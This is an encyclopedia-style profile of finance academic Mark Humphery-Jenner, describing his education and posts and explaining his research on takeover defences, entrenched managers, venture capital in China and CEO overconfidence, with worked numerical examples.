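# Mark Humphery-Jenner: finance research, corporate governance and public commentary

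## Education, academic posts and field of research

Mark Humphery-Jenner teaches finance in Sydney, where he is an associate professor in the business school of the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He studies takeovers, venture capital, chief executives and company law. Much of his work concerns what it costs shareholders when managers are hard to remove or overconfident. He also writes often for the press on business and economic policy.

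### Degrees

Associate Professor Mark Humphery-Jenner's staff page at UNSW lists seven degrees. He has bachelor's degrees in commerce and law from UNSW, both with first-class honours, and received the University Medal in commerce. He also has master of science degrees from Columbia University and the University of Washington, and doctorates from UNSW and two Dutch universities, Tilburg and Leiden.

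Humphery-Jenner received his doctorate in finance from UNSW in 2012, according to his entry in RePEc, an index of economics research, and his author note in Board Agenda, a magazine on company boards. His former department's list, *PhD Alumni Top Publications*, includes a 2015 article on overconfident chief executives that he wrote with two colleagues.

Leiden's law faculty awarded Humphery-Jenner his doctorate on 16 April 2013 for work on judicial review, a very different subject from takeovers. In *Establishing an Effective Dialog between Courts and Agencies* (2013), he examined how courts should treat a government agency's reading of the law it administers. Suppose a statute tells an agency to ban unsafe toys, the agency decides that "unsafe" covers toys with small magnets, and a manufacturer sues. If the court gives the agency's reading no weight, judges end up making toy policy, but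 if it always accepts that reading, the agency in effect writes its own law. Humphery-Jenner argued that the arrangement produces principled results only when legislators, courts and administrators communicate in a principled way. He wanted to improve judicial review in the United States and offer suggestions to the European Union, where the doctrines were still developing.

There is much less information about Tilburg. Humphery-Jenner held that doctorate by April 2013, since the short curriculum vitae in the Leiden thesis includes it. He was evidently attached to UNSW and Tilburg at the same time, because two papers list him at both universities: Humphery-Jenner and Powell's 2011 article on Australian takeovers, *Firm size, takeover profitability, and the effectiveness of the market*, and Humphery-Jenner, Sautner and Suchard's 2012 discussion paper, *Cross-Border Mergers and Acquisitions*.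 The 2013 curriculum vitae mentions neither master's degree. He may have taken them later, or the one-paragraph biography may have left them out.

The earliest entries in UNSW's *Select Publications* for Humphery-Jenner are two law articles from 2009. One is about the interpretation of statutes, the theme of the Leiden thesis. The other is about when "fraud on the market" gives investors a right to damages. According to that theory, a company's lie moves its share price, so anyone who buys at the false price suffers a loss, even if they never read the lie. This legal argument relies on a claim from finance about how prices absorb information. Shareholder lawsuits became one of his lasting subjects.

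His first finance articles followed in 2011. Besides the takeover study with Ronan Powell, RePEc lists a technical paper on volume-weighted average price (VWAP) trading. VWAP is the total value of a share's trades over the day divided by the number of shares traded. Large investors often split an order into small pieces and try to match that average, because one big purchase would raise the price they pay.

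### Posts, grants and books

Humphery-Jenner has taught in various capacities since 2006 and became an assistant professor of finance in 2012, according to UNSW. The university's biography now calls him an associate professor but doesn't date the promotion. His profile in BusinessThink, the business school's magazine, includes a summary of an article on Virgin Australia that calls him an associate professor, and UNSW dates that article to 22 April 2020. Board Agenda uses the title beside an article from February 2017, but this is weak evidence for the earlier date because magazines update their author notes. He was probably promoted by April 2020, and possibly some years before.

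Soon after finishing his doctorates, Humphery-Jenner received two awards from the Australian Research Council, the government body that funds much of the country's university research. They were a Discovery Grant for 2014 to 2016 (DP140103039) and a 2014 Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, which is for people who recently finished a doctorate.

Most of his finance research is joint work. He wrote several of the takeover papers with Powell, most of the venture capital papers with Jo-Ann Suchard of UNSW, and the main papers on chief executives with Vikram Nanda and often Suman Banerjee. He wrote most of the law articles alone.

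UNSW also lists five books under his name alone, and their titles suggest they are practical or instructional. They are *Valuation Guide* (2018), *Regression Handbook* and *Venture Capital and Private Equity* (both published by Amazon in 2021), and *Bank and Financial Institution Management* and *Econometrics and Empirical Analysis* (both 2026). He has also written chapters for other people's books, including one for a 2023 Asian Development Bank volume, which discusses whether directors have a duty to consider social and environmental impact.

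UNSW gives few details of Humphery-Jenner's work outside universities. It says he worked in investment banking and then consulted for hedge funds, but doesn't name the firms or give dates. His publications closest to this work are the VWAP paper and a 2013 chapter with E. Wu on trading costs in emerging markets.

### Managers and other people's money

A large listed company may have a hundred thousand owners and a dozen people who run it. Those dozen spend the owners' money, but their interests differ from the owners'. Suppose a chief executive owns 0.5% of the company's shares and is considering a takeover that would destroy $100 million of the company's value. The chief executive's own shares would lose $500,000. But bigger companies pay their chief executives more, and if the deal brought a raise of $300,000 a year, the chief executive would be ahead within two years, while the other shareholders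 would lose $99.5 million. Economists call this conflict an agency problem, and they call buying companies for the sake of size "empire building".

The owners could stop such a deal if they acted together, but they usually don't, because each has too little at stake and would benefit if someone else did the work. An investor with $10,000 in the company loses perhaps $200 on a bad takeover, too little to justify a week of reading accounts and calling other shareholders.

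Corporate governance consists of the rules and bodies, developed through law and business practice, that shareholders and directors use to choose, supervise and remove a company's managers. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and approves large deals. But directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, and sometimes for their seats. Shareholders elect the directors, but anyone who wants to replace them has to pay for a campaign whose benefits all shareholders share. Shareholders can also sue when they believe the company misled them, but the company or its insurer usually pays, so the money comes partly from the shareholders themselves and seldom from the managers who misled them.

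Takeovers work differently, because one party gets much of the reward for fixing the problem. Say a badly run company's shares trade at $10 and would be worth $14 under better managers. A bidder offers $12. The shareholders gain $2 a share, and the bidder, after replacing the managers, gains another $2. No one has to organise a hundred thousand shareholders, since each only has to accept a good price. The threat of a bid may also improve how companies are run, because managers who fear one have a reason to keep the share price up. Researchers call this the market for corporate control.

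A good deal of Humphery-Jenner's research concerns takeovers as both a punishment for poor management and evidence of it. A takeover can remove bad managers at the target company, but it is also one of the most common ways for bad managers at the bidder to waste money.

An entrenched manager is one whom shareholders or an outside bidder would find hard to remove. Managers can be entrenched because the board is friendly or because the company is too large for most bidders to afford. They can also be protected by a takeover defence, often called an "anti-takeover provision". This is a rule in a company's charter or in law that hinders a hostile takeover, meaning one that the target's board opposes. One common defence staggers the directors' terms so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. Even a bidder who wins every contest then needs two annual meetings to get a majority.

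The poison pill is harsher, and American boards can usually adopt one without asking the shareholders. Once a bidder's stake passes some threshold, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a discount. In a hypothetical case, a company has 100 million shares at $10 each, and a bidder triggers the pill by buying 15 million of them for $150 million. The other holders then buy 85 million new shares at $5. The company now has $425 million more cash but 185 million shares, each worth about $7.70. The bidder's stake has shrunk from 15% to about 8% and is worth roughly $116 million. Few bidders trigger a pill, and they instead negotiate with the board or withdraw.

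Researchers disagree about whether takeover defences harm shareholders. Defences protect the managers a bidder would most like to replace. But a board that can refuse a first offer may get a better one, and managers who do not fear a sudden bid may invest in research that takes ten years to produce returns. Both effects could easily occur at once in different companies, and Humphery-Jenner has published studies that bear on each. Australian companies largely lack such defences, which allowed Humphery-Jenner and Powell to examine whether a company's size alone protects its managers.

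Venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in return for shares, raises the same conflict. It is related to private equity, which *Economics of Private Equity*, a survey from the CFA Institute, describes as buying listed or private companies, typically through specialist funds, to raise their value over some years and then sell them. The survey puts private equity's worldwide assets at $3.3 trillion in 2022. Shares in a young private company have no daily market price, and the company faces no threat of a hostile takeover, so venture investors rely on closer control. They often take board seats and pay out money in stages, so that a founder who misses the targets may not get the next instalment. But the fund's managers also need oversight, because they are investing other people's money, usually that of pension funds and other institutions.

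### Measuring what a decision was worth

Researchers usually measure whether a takeover helped or hurt shareholders by the abnormal return, which is a share's return around the event minus the return expected had the event not happened. To calculate the expected return, they generally use some months of data from before the event to estimate how much the share tends to move when the whole market moves, then apply that relation to the market's return on the day in question.

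In an invented example, a company worth $4 billion announces that it will buy a rival, and its shares fall by 1.3%. Given the market's movement that day, they should have risen by 0.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.3% − 0.2% = −1.5%. By this measure, investors think the deal made the bidder about $60 million poorer (1.5% of $4 billion).

A single deal proves very little, since a share can easily move 2% in a day for reasons unrelated to the announcement. An average over many deals is more reliable. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 2% and the deals are independent, the noise in an average over 400 deals has a standard deviation of 2% divided by the square root of 400, or 0.1%. An average abnormal return of −1.5% would then be very hard to explain by chance. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days around the announcement, which captures slower reactions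 but adds noise.

Humphery-Jenner has repeatedly studied how company size affects takeovers, which requires looking at both percentage returns and dollar amounts. Percentages alone can mislead when companies differ greatly in size. If nine bidders worth $100 million each gain 2% on their announcements and one worth $40 billion loses 1%, the average abnormal return is 1.7%, but the nine gain $18 million in total while the large one loses $400 million.

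The measure also captures only what investors believed at the time, and they may have been wrong about the deal. If news of a bid leaked a week early, part of the reaction falls outside the days the researcher counts. The price can also react to other information in the announcement. If a bidder pays with its own shares instead of cash, investors may suspect that its managers think those shares are overpriced, and the price can fall even if the purchase is a good one.

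## Studies of takeovers and venture capital

### How entrenched managers lose money

By the late 2000s, researchers had shown that American companies with many takeover defences made worse acquisitions than companies with few. In *The sources of value destruction in acquisitions by entrenched managers*, Harford, Humphery-Jenner and Powell (2012) examined whether managers at the heavily defended companies lost money by buying the wrong targets, paying in the wrong form, or paying too much.

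The study covered 3,935 acquisitions that listed US companies completed between 1990 and 2005. It classed managers as entrenched if their company had at least ten of 24 takeover defences, and these companies made 1,905 of the deals. The comparison group, companies with fewer than ten defences and no staggered board, made 1,135. The number of defences is a crude measure of whether anyone could remove a chief executive, but the heavily defended companies also looked weakly supervised in other ways. Their chief executives owned less of the company (2.2% of the shares on average, against 3.5%) and received less of their pay in shares and options.

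Over the five days around the announcement, defended buyers had an average abnormal return of −0.04%, compared with +0.84% for the comparison group. After adjusting for the buyer's size, age, debt and past performance and for features of the deal, the authors estimated the difference associated with entrenchment at about 0.5 percentage points. For a defended buyer of average size, worth $5.7 billion, that is about $30 million a deal.

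Some of the loss came from the choice of target. Private companies tend to be better purchases than listed ones, partly because their owners can't easily sell their shares and so accept a lower price. Across the whole sample, buyers gained 0.8% on private targets and lost 1.5% on listed ones. Private companies made up 32% of the defended buyers' targets, against 39% in the comparison group.

Harford and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the loss to this avoidance of private targets, but their averages suggest that the portion is small. If the comparison group had bought the same mix of private companies, listed companies and subsidiaries as the defended buyers, and had earned its usual return on each type, its average return would have fallen by only about 0.06 percentage points, out of a gap of 0.87. Most of the gap arose because defended buyers did worse with the same kind of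 target. On private companies, for example, they gained 0.5%, while the comparison group gained 1.4%.

The form of payment is more suggestive. If a buyer pays for a private company with its own shares, the founder who sold it may end up with 5% of the combined company, which is a reason to monitor the managers and gives the founder votes to oppose them. A founder paid in cash gets no such stake. All-share purchases of private companies made up 6.1% of the defended buyers' deals and 9.8% of the comparison group's. Defended buyers were also less likely to pay in shares for a listed company that already had a large shareholder.

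This looks like managers avoiding supervision, but it could also be because the defended companies were older and generated more spare cash, which companies tend to spend. The pattern remains after adjusting for cash flow and age, though the authors accept that they can't establish motive. They also found that when defended buyers used shares to buy a private company, their returns rose steeply with the size of that company, which would make sense if investors welcome a powerful new shareholder. That estimate is shaky because only two of these deals were worth more than half as much as the buyer.

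Buyers with takeover defences paid an average premium of 65% over the target's share price 35 days before the announcement, while the comparison group paid 73%. Entrenched managers paid lower premiums but still lost money, because they bought companies that were worth less to them.

For example, a listed company might be worth $100 million alone and $140 million to a buyer that can use its factories. That buyer could pay $130 million and gain $10 million. Another buyer, with no use for the factories, might be able to raise the company's value to only $105 million. If it paid $120 million, it would lose $15 million despite paying a lower premium.

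To distinguish overpaying from choosing poor targets, Harford and colleagues added together the returns of buyer and target. A premium only transfers money between the two groups of shareholders, so the combined return reflects the value investors expect the merger itself to create. It was 0.1% for defended buyers and 1.7% for the comparison group. Relative to their industries, the defended buyers' operating income also fell further, from 4.8% of assets before the merger to 3.6% over the next three years, compared with a fall from 6.3% to 5.8% for the comparison group. The difference between those declines could be chance, but after adjusting for performance before the merger, the researchers found a significant gap of about 1.4 percentage points.

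### When defences may help

In *Takeover defenses, innovation, and value creation*, Humphery-Jenner (2014) argued that the same defences can be useful at companies that investors find hard to value. A well-run software or medical company may have a low share price because outsiders can't judge its projects. A low price attracts bidders looking for a bargain, and managers usually lose their jobs after a hostile takeover. Managers who fear this may avoid ambitious projects and choose safe ones with quick results. If defences remove that fear, managers may choose the better projects.

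Humphery-Jenner's working paper *Anti-takeover Provisions as a Source of Innovation and Value Creation* (2011) sets out this argument as a mathematical model. A bidder attacks if the company's value falls below some threshold, and defences lower the threshold because they make an attack more expensive. The manager will accept only a small chance of falling below it. With normally distributed returns, this gives a simple condition for any project the manager will consider:

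expected value − z × standard deviation ≥ threshold

Here z depends on how much risk the manager will tolerate, and is about 1.645 for a 5% chance of attack. Suppose a safe project would make the company worth $105 million on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million, so the left side is about $97 million. A research project would make it worth $120 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so the left side is about $87 million. If bidders attack below $90 million, the manager has to choose the safe project. If defences lower the threshold to $85 million, the manager can choose the research project, which makes shareholders $15 million better off on average. At a company whose projects are all fairly safe, the condition holds without defences, so they bring no such benefit.

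The manager's only fault in this model is timidity. The manager's pay rises with the company's value, and the main version includes no reward for size itself. The model therefore explains how takeover defences could help, but whether that benefit outweighs the empire building they also allow has to be tested with data.

Humphery-Jenner tested the idea on the same 3,935 acquisitions. He identified hard-to-value buyers in five ways: making software, being in the medical industry, and being in the top quarter of companies on each of three measures of how much analysts struggled to forecast their earnings. The table gives the estimated effect of having ten or more defences on the buyer's five-day abnormal return, in percentage points. The right-hand column adds the general effect of defences to the extra effect estimated for hard-to-value companies.

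| How the paper identifies hard-to-value buyers | Effect of defences at other companies | Effect of defences at hard-to-value companies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.76 | +1.10 |
| Medical | −0.67 | +1.19 |
| Analysts disagree with one another | −0.71 | +0.22 |
| Forecasts change a lot during the year | −0.86 | +0.46 |
| Forecasts are far from actual earnings | −0.68 | +2.45 |

Takeover defences have better results at hard-to-value companies than at others, whichever of the five measures is used to identify them. When the measure is analyst disagreement, though, the difference is only weakly significant and the net benefit is close to zero. The groups are also small. Software companies made 408 of the acquisitions and medical companies 164, and only 27% of the software buyers and 44% of the medical buyers were heavily defended.

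He also found that, a year after the deal, defended hard-to-value buyers had a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets than one would expect from the separate effects of being defended and being hard to value. The evidence on innovation is weaker than it appears, because one of the main measures mostly repeats the share-price result. It counts a deal as value-creating innovation if research spending rose afterwards and the buyer's share price reacted well to the announcement, but research spending rose after about 91% of all the deals.

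The argument also holds only if takeover defences stop bargain hunters without protecting managers who waste money. Humphery-Jenner therefore checked which buyers received a takeover bid themselves within four years. On four of the five measures, defended hard-to-value companies were significantly less likely to receive one. This protection seemed to disappear if they had made an acquisition that investors disliked, but the evidence for this is thin. The result is significant on only three measures, and on one of those, forecast error, the very large estimate depends on an empty category, because no undefended company that made such an acquisition received a bid.

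### How both findings can hold

The two studies use the same deals and nearly the same definition of a defended company, and their results are numerically consistent. Roughly 110 of the 1,905 acquisitions by defended buyers were by software companies, which gained 1.15% on average. The other 1,800 or so lost an average of 0.11%. The overall average is −0.04%, the figure in Harford and colleagues' study. Defences are associated with bad acquisitions overall because most listed companies are not especially hard to value.

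Investors can judge managers fairly well at a mature company with steady profits, where a low share price usually means something is wrong and a takeover defence protects whoever caused it. A low price is much weaker evidence about the managers of a company whose main asset is an unfinished drug. In *Takeover Defenses as Drivers of Innovation and Value-Creation*, Humphery-Jenner (2013) therefore recommended defences only for some companies and warned that they can lead to inefficient governance elsewhere.

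The same company can move from one situation to the other. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021) found that defences are associated with higher value at young companies and lower value as companies age, because companies rarely remove them. A staggered board that protected a start-up's research may still protect the managers of a slow-growing, cash-rich company twenty years later. This fits the 2012 sample, in which defended buyers had been listed for 27 years on average and the comparison group for 19. In their research survey *Corporate takeover defenses*, Karpoff and Wittry (2023) also conclude that costs and benefits vary between companies and over a company's life.

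Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian (2014), however, found in *Corporate Governance and Innovation* that companies innovated most when takeover pressure was either very weak or very strong, and least in between. If that is right, adding a few defences could reduce innovation at a company that is fully exposed to takeovers.

### Companies choose their own defences

The main objection to both studies is that the defences were not randomly assigned. Poor managers may adopt them because they expect trouble, and would have made bad acquisitions anyway. The bias can also run the other way. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018), companies with more innovation and better managers before their stock-market listing adopted more and stronger defences when they listed. Good acquisitions by defended innovative companies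 might then be due to good managers rather than the defences.

Companies can't be divided cleanly into defended and undefended. *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) points out that a company without a poison pill today still has a "shadow" pill, which its board can adopt when a bidder appears.

Harford and colleagues answered the objection mainly by adding controls. They measured a chief executive's quality by the company's growth in operating income, relative to its industry, over the three years before the deal. Better chief executives made better acquisitions, but the penalty for defended companies remained, and it also remained when the researchers split the sample by age and growth prospects. They also used a statistical method that accounts for premiums and returns affecting each other, but it addresses the choice of price, not the choice of defences.

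In the working paper, Humphery-Jenner also predicted each company's number of takeover defences from factors such as its size and performance, its chief executive's age and pay, and whether shareholders had recently sued it. He then used only the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. Each unexplained defence was still associated with lower returns at ordinary companies, and significantly less so at hard-to-value ones.

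However, defences that were less harmful were not always helpful. When the estimates are added together, an extra defence raised returns by about 0.15 percentage points at software companies and 0.07 at medical ones, but lowered them by 0.08 or 0.09 at companies whose forecasts varied over the year or whose analysts disagreed. The method also removes only the influence of factors the researcher can observe. If ambitious managers both adopt defences and choose good targets, the unexplained part still includes the effect of their ambition. In *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, Carline and Gogineni (2021) still described the causal effects of individual companies' defences as "hitherto unexplored".

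### A change in European law

A change in the law can avoid the problem, because the companies affected didn't choose it. In April 2004 the European Union adopted a directive on takeovers and gave its members until May 2006 to put it into national law. The directive aimed to encourage good takeovers by making national rules more alike. Under its board neutrality rule, which governments could opt out of, a target's directors may not obstruct a bid without shareholders' approval. Its mandatory bid rule requires anyone who gains control of a company to offer to buy the remaining shares.

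Humphery-Jenner (2012), in *The impact of the EU takeover directive on takeover performance*, tested whether the directive worked or instead encouraged empire building. He was concerned that it might make takeovers harder. For example, a mandatory bid protects small shareholders but forces a buyer who wanted 40% of a company to find the money for all of it. With fewer bidders to fear, managers might become less careful with their own acquisitions.

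He compared European buyers with buyers from elsewhere, before and after the directive. Afterwards, European companies made less profitable acquisitions, judged by share-price reactions, and took longer to complete them. The affected companies' assets also grew faster. Because this growth came through worse acquisitions, it looks more like empire building than a sign of health.

Other changes in Europe at the same time weaken this comparison. Ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004, and listed companies had to adopt international accounting standards from 2005. Anything that affected only European buyers could be mistaken for an effect of the directive.

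Dissanaike, Drobetz and Momtaz (2016), in *Legal Shareholder Rights and Acquirer Returns*, reached the opposite conclusion after studying 3,085 acquisitions from 2001 to 2011 in the fifteen older member states. The directive substantially strengthened shareholders' rights in six of these countries, while the others already had its main rules. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of events that affected all fifteen equally. Buyers' returns rose in the six countries relative to the others, though the gain was smaller where the reform disrupted existing practice more.

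Both measurements could be correct, since European buyers as a group may have fallen behind the rest of the world while buyers in the six countries fell behind less. But if the directive caused the decline, the decline should have been largest where the law changed most. This makes the entrenchment explanation less likely, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the two samples differ and Dissanaike and colleagues excluded deals that crossed the borders of the fifteen countries.

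Enforcement may matter as well. A later analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) put the improvement in buyers' returns at 4–5%, but only in countries with strong enforcement, such as Finland and Sweden. It found no measurable gain in Ireland and Greece, where enforcement was weak. The 4–5% effect is eight to ten times the penalty Harford and colleagues found for entrenched managers in America, which is a reason to treat its size with some caution.

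### Foreign venture capital in China

Venture investors closely supervise the companies they back, so it may matter a good deal who those investors are. Humphery-Jenner and Jo-Ann Suchard studied this in China, where both foreign and domestic venture capitalists were investing.

In *Foreign venture capitalists and the internationalization of entrepreneurial companies*, Humphery-Jenner and Suchard (2013) studied a large database of venture-backed Chinese companies and found that a foreign venture capitalist made a company more likely to list its shares on a foreign exchange. A foreign investor may know the banks, lawyers and fund managers a company needs for a listing in New York, and the investor's name may reassure buyers who have never heard of the company.

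Foreign funds also had their own reason to prefer a foreign listing. The policy paper *China's Experience in Building a Venture Capital Sector* explains that listing abroad was the most reliable way for them to earn returns in US dollars, because China offered no clear route for taking profits out of the mainland. The effect therefore probably depended in part on China's capital rules, and might be weaker in a country that lets investors withdraw their money freely. The selection problem from the takeover studies also applies here, since foreign funds may pick companies that already plan to list abroad.

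Humphery-Jenner and Suchard's other paper on China, *Foreign VCs and venture success* (2013), examined whether foreign investors help the companies they back succeed. Bertoni and Groh studied the same question in *The Benefit of Cross-Border Investments in the Chinese Emerging Venture Capital* (2022), using data on 22,602 venture capital and private equity investments in 14,618 Chinese companies between 2007 and 2016. They compared the success rates of foreign and domestic investments and found a significant benefit from foreign capital.

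In his remaining 2013 paper on private investment, published in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, Humphery-Jenner considered how knowledge sharing, risk aversion and limited attention affect how widely a private equity fund should spread its money. A fund that owns both a hospital chain and a software company may learn something from one that helps the other. It can also take on a riskier project at either, because a single failure won't ruin it. But its partners have limited time, and one who sits on twelve boards in six industries may not notice trouble at any of the companies.

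## Studies of overconfident chief executives and shareholder lawsuits

### Identifying an overconfident chief executive

An overconfident chief executive may overpay for a company believing that the deal will make shareholders richer, while an empire builder who overpays at least suspects that they will lose money. Giving the empire builder more shares might therefore prevent the deal, but it will do little to deter an overconfident executive who already expects the deal to succeed.

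Few chief executives will take a personality test for researchers, so researchers judge their overconfidence from their personal investments. An executive stock option gives its holder the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price once the option vests, which happens after a waiting period. Chief executives already depend on the company for their salary and reputation, so a cautious one would exercise valuable options soon after they vest, sell the shares and invest elsewhere. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied the personal portfolios of chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and treated those who kept valuable options after they vested as overconfident.

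The usual measure is how far the options are "in the money":

confidence = (share price − exercise price) ÷ exercise price

If the share price is $70 and the exercise price is $40, an option is 75% in the money ($30 ÷ $40). *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) sets the cut-off at 67%. Chief executives whose vested options average at least that much on two or more occasions count as overconfident from the first occasion, so one at 75% would qualify if the average reached 67% again. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), a draft of Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda's study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, divides by the share price instead, which gives 43% in the same example. It uses that figure directly and also identifies the top quarter of chief executives each year.

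Executives may also hold options because they know good news that the market doesn't, enjoy risk, or want to delay the tax due on exercise. Banerjee and his co-authors reply that executives who held on earned poor returns, which would be unlikely if they had inside knowledge. They also point out that extra risk adds little to the value of an option this far in the money, so holding it gives the executive little reason to take risks with the company. Some executives may still hold options because they enjoy risk.

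They respond more generally by using measures that don't involve options. One counts how often newspapers describe a chief executive as confident or optimistic. Another identifies chief executives who bought their own company's shares and then earned less on them over the next 180 days than market movements would imply. The main lawsuit results hold with both. However, Banerjee and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.002 between the share-purchase measure and the 67% rule. They suggest that the two capture different aspects of behaviour, but if so, it is hard to be sure that both capture overconfidence.

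The option measure also rises and falls with the share price. In the 2014 draft, its average fell from 0.34 in 2007 to 0.17 in 2008, when the stock market crashed. Comparing chief executives within the same year removes the effect of market movements but not of their own company's success. The lawsuit study therefore includes a repeat of the test without the part of the measure explained by the company's share return, and the results were similar.

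Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked a related measure against detailed personality assessments. The executives it picked out had many traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence, but they also had lower general ability. In one comparison of 64 chief executives, those executives scored 3.07 on listening skills, against 3.51 for the others. These findings support the measure but complicate its use, because poor ability could partly explain bad investments by option-holders.

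### Sarbanes-Oxley as a restraint

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, made chief executives certify the accounts personally, and increased the penalties for fraud. At about the same time, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began requiring most directors at listed companies to be independent.

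Lawmakers were mainly worried about dishonesty. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, asked whether the changes also helped with honest overconfidence, since a chief executive now had to persuade more people who didn't work for them. The 2014 draft used about 22,000 annual observations of large American companies between 1992 and 2012. In simplified form, its main equation is:

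investment next year = a × confidence + b × confidence × (1 from 2002, otherwise 0) + other factors

The first coefficient, a, measures the extra investment by confident chief executives before the Act, and b measures how it changed afterwards. The estimates were 1.883 and −1.401, so about three-quarters of the extra investment disappeared. When the authors followed the same companies over time, the reduction was a little under two-thirds. Companies with confident leaders also became less risky.

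The study tested whether investment fell because boards were blocking good projects, and found evidence against it. Before the Act, research spending by confident chief executives was associated with lower company value, relative to the industry. After the Act, that association disappeared, and confidence became associated with higher operating earnings and a higher market value relative to assets.

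The evidence on acquisitions is less convincing. The market's immediate reaction to confident chief executives' deal announcements didn't change significantly. Their deals did improve when measured by returns over many months, but those returns are affected by much more than the deal.

Other events around 2002 included the aftermath of the technology crash and a cut in dividend tax. To separate the Act's effects from theirs, the authors looked at companies that had met its main board requirements in every year from 1998 to 2001. The new rules changed less for these companies, but the crash and the tax cut affected them like other companies. Among them, the link between confidence and behaviour showed almost no significant change. The exceptions were company-specific risk and, under most definitions of compliance, dividends. The authors accept that the tax cut probably explains part of the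 rise in dividends.

They also found no similar changes among the least confident quarter of chief executives. The main results held when they excluded technology companies, the crash years, or companies that changed chief executive around 2002. However, only about 7,500 observations had the board data needed for the compliance test, and a real effect can easily become statistically insignificant in a smaller sample.

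Some of the better performance may also have been cosmetic. In *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015), Karla Johnstone described research with two colleagues on earnings management, the use of accounting choices or the timing of spending to make profits look better. They found that overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to raise reported profits through accruals after the Act. An accrual records income or costs before or after the cash moves, so a company can report a sale this year that the customer pays for next year. Johnstone concluded that at least some of the improved operating performance did not reflect long-term value. That weakens the earnings result, though it doesn't explain why investment and risk fell.

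Kay and Vojtech were more sceptical about the new board rules in general. In *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, they found that the rules didn't reduce excess pay or make boards replace chief executives more often, and that the companies most affected didn't outperform the market. The rules could still help at companies with overconfident leaders, but these findings are a reason not to treat independent directors as a general remedy.

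Overconfidence should affect what a company sells as well as what it buys. Humphery-Jenner and three co-authors studied this in *Divestitures and CEO overconfidence* (2026), which UNSW lists among his publications. Overconfidence could make sales either less or more likely. A chief executive who thinks a struggling division is about to recover may refuse a fair offer for it. But Malmendier and Tate argued that overconfident chief executives regard outside finance as too expensive. A chief executive with that view who needs cash for a project might sell a division rather than issue shares that seem underpriced.

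### Options as cheap pay

Using data from 1992 to 2011, Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2016) found in *Executive overconfidence and compensation structure* that overconfident chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options, although a board might be expected to give fewer options to someone who already takes too many risks. Overconfident executives below the chief executive also received more options.

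One explanation, which the authors call exploitation, is that options are a cheap way to pay an optimistic chief executive. Suppose a grant is realistically worth $1 million but the chief executive values it at $1.5 million. The board can offer the grant in place of $1.5 million in salary and save shareholders $500,000.

The alternative is that options persuade an optimist to attempt worthwhile projects that a realist would refuse. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation* (Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues, 2014), gave a numerical example, shown here in millions of dollars. A project pays $6 million if it succeeds, and the true chance of success is 20%. The chief executive values the effort required at $1 million and a risky dollar at 70 cents. A realist would need a success bonus of 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7), or $7.14 million, more than the project can pay. Someone who believes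 the chance is 40% needs only 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7), or $3.57 million. The company then gains 0.2 × (6 − 3.57), or about $0.49 million on average.

The two explanations are more similar than they seem. At the true odds, that bonus is worth about $0.71 million on average, less than the value of the effort the chief executive gives in return, so the company still benefits from the chief executive's mistake.

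*Executive Overconfidence and Compensation Structure* (Lisic 2015) tested the explanations by looking at chief executives with enough bargaining power to demand higher pay. If boards are exploiting optimism, the extra pay should come as options, which optimists overvalue. If boards use options to motivate, and the chief executive already has enough of them, the extra pay should come as cash. The paper reported that it came as options. The response to a change in accounting rules also fit the exploitation explanation. When FAS 123R made companies record options as an expense at fair value, boards cut them, and overconfident chief executives received larger increases in cash and shares, as expected if they had overvalued the options they lost.

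The 2014 draft had reached the opposite conclusion from data covering almost the same years. It found that more bargaining power was associated with fewer options for overconfident chief executives, and that cutting options under the accounting rule reduced the value of their companies. The evidence that boards give overconfident executives more options is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they do it. Lisic suggested that regulators may not need to limit incentive pay if its main purpose is exploitation, but this depends on the less certain evidence about boards' motives.

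### Who gets sued

In a securities class action, shareholders sue together, claiming the company misled them. Under the main American rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that someone deliberately or recklessly made a false statement or left out bad news. They don't usually have to show that they read the statement, because courts accept the fraud-on-the-market theory, which Humphery-Jenner wrote about in 2009.

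Overconfidence could lead to such lawsuits even when a chief executive has no intent to defraud. For example, a chief executive might learn in October that an important product is six months late, but tell investors that everything is on schedule because he or she is sure the engineers will catch up. If the company admits the delay in January and the shares fall 30%, everyone who bought shares in between may have a claim.

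Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 1,375 lawsuits between 1996 and 2012, in a sample of more than 22,000 annual company observations. Companies whose chief executives were not overconfident had about a 4.5% chance of being sued in a given year. Overconfidence added about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Overconfidence among other senior executives added further risk, but among junior executives it made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that aggressive companies simply attract both lawsuits and overconfident people.

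Lying could also explain the link between overconfidence and lawsuits. A chief executive who lies about the company's prospects pushes up the share price, which puts the executive's options deep in the money and makes the executive look overconfident. The authors therefore also measured confidence using only behaviour after the year of the lawsuit, and the result was similar. Suits against overconfident chief executives were about as likely to succeed as others, so the extra suits don't seem to be mostly frivolous.

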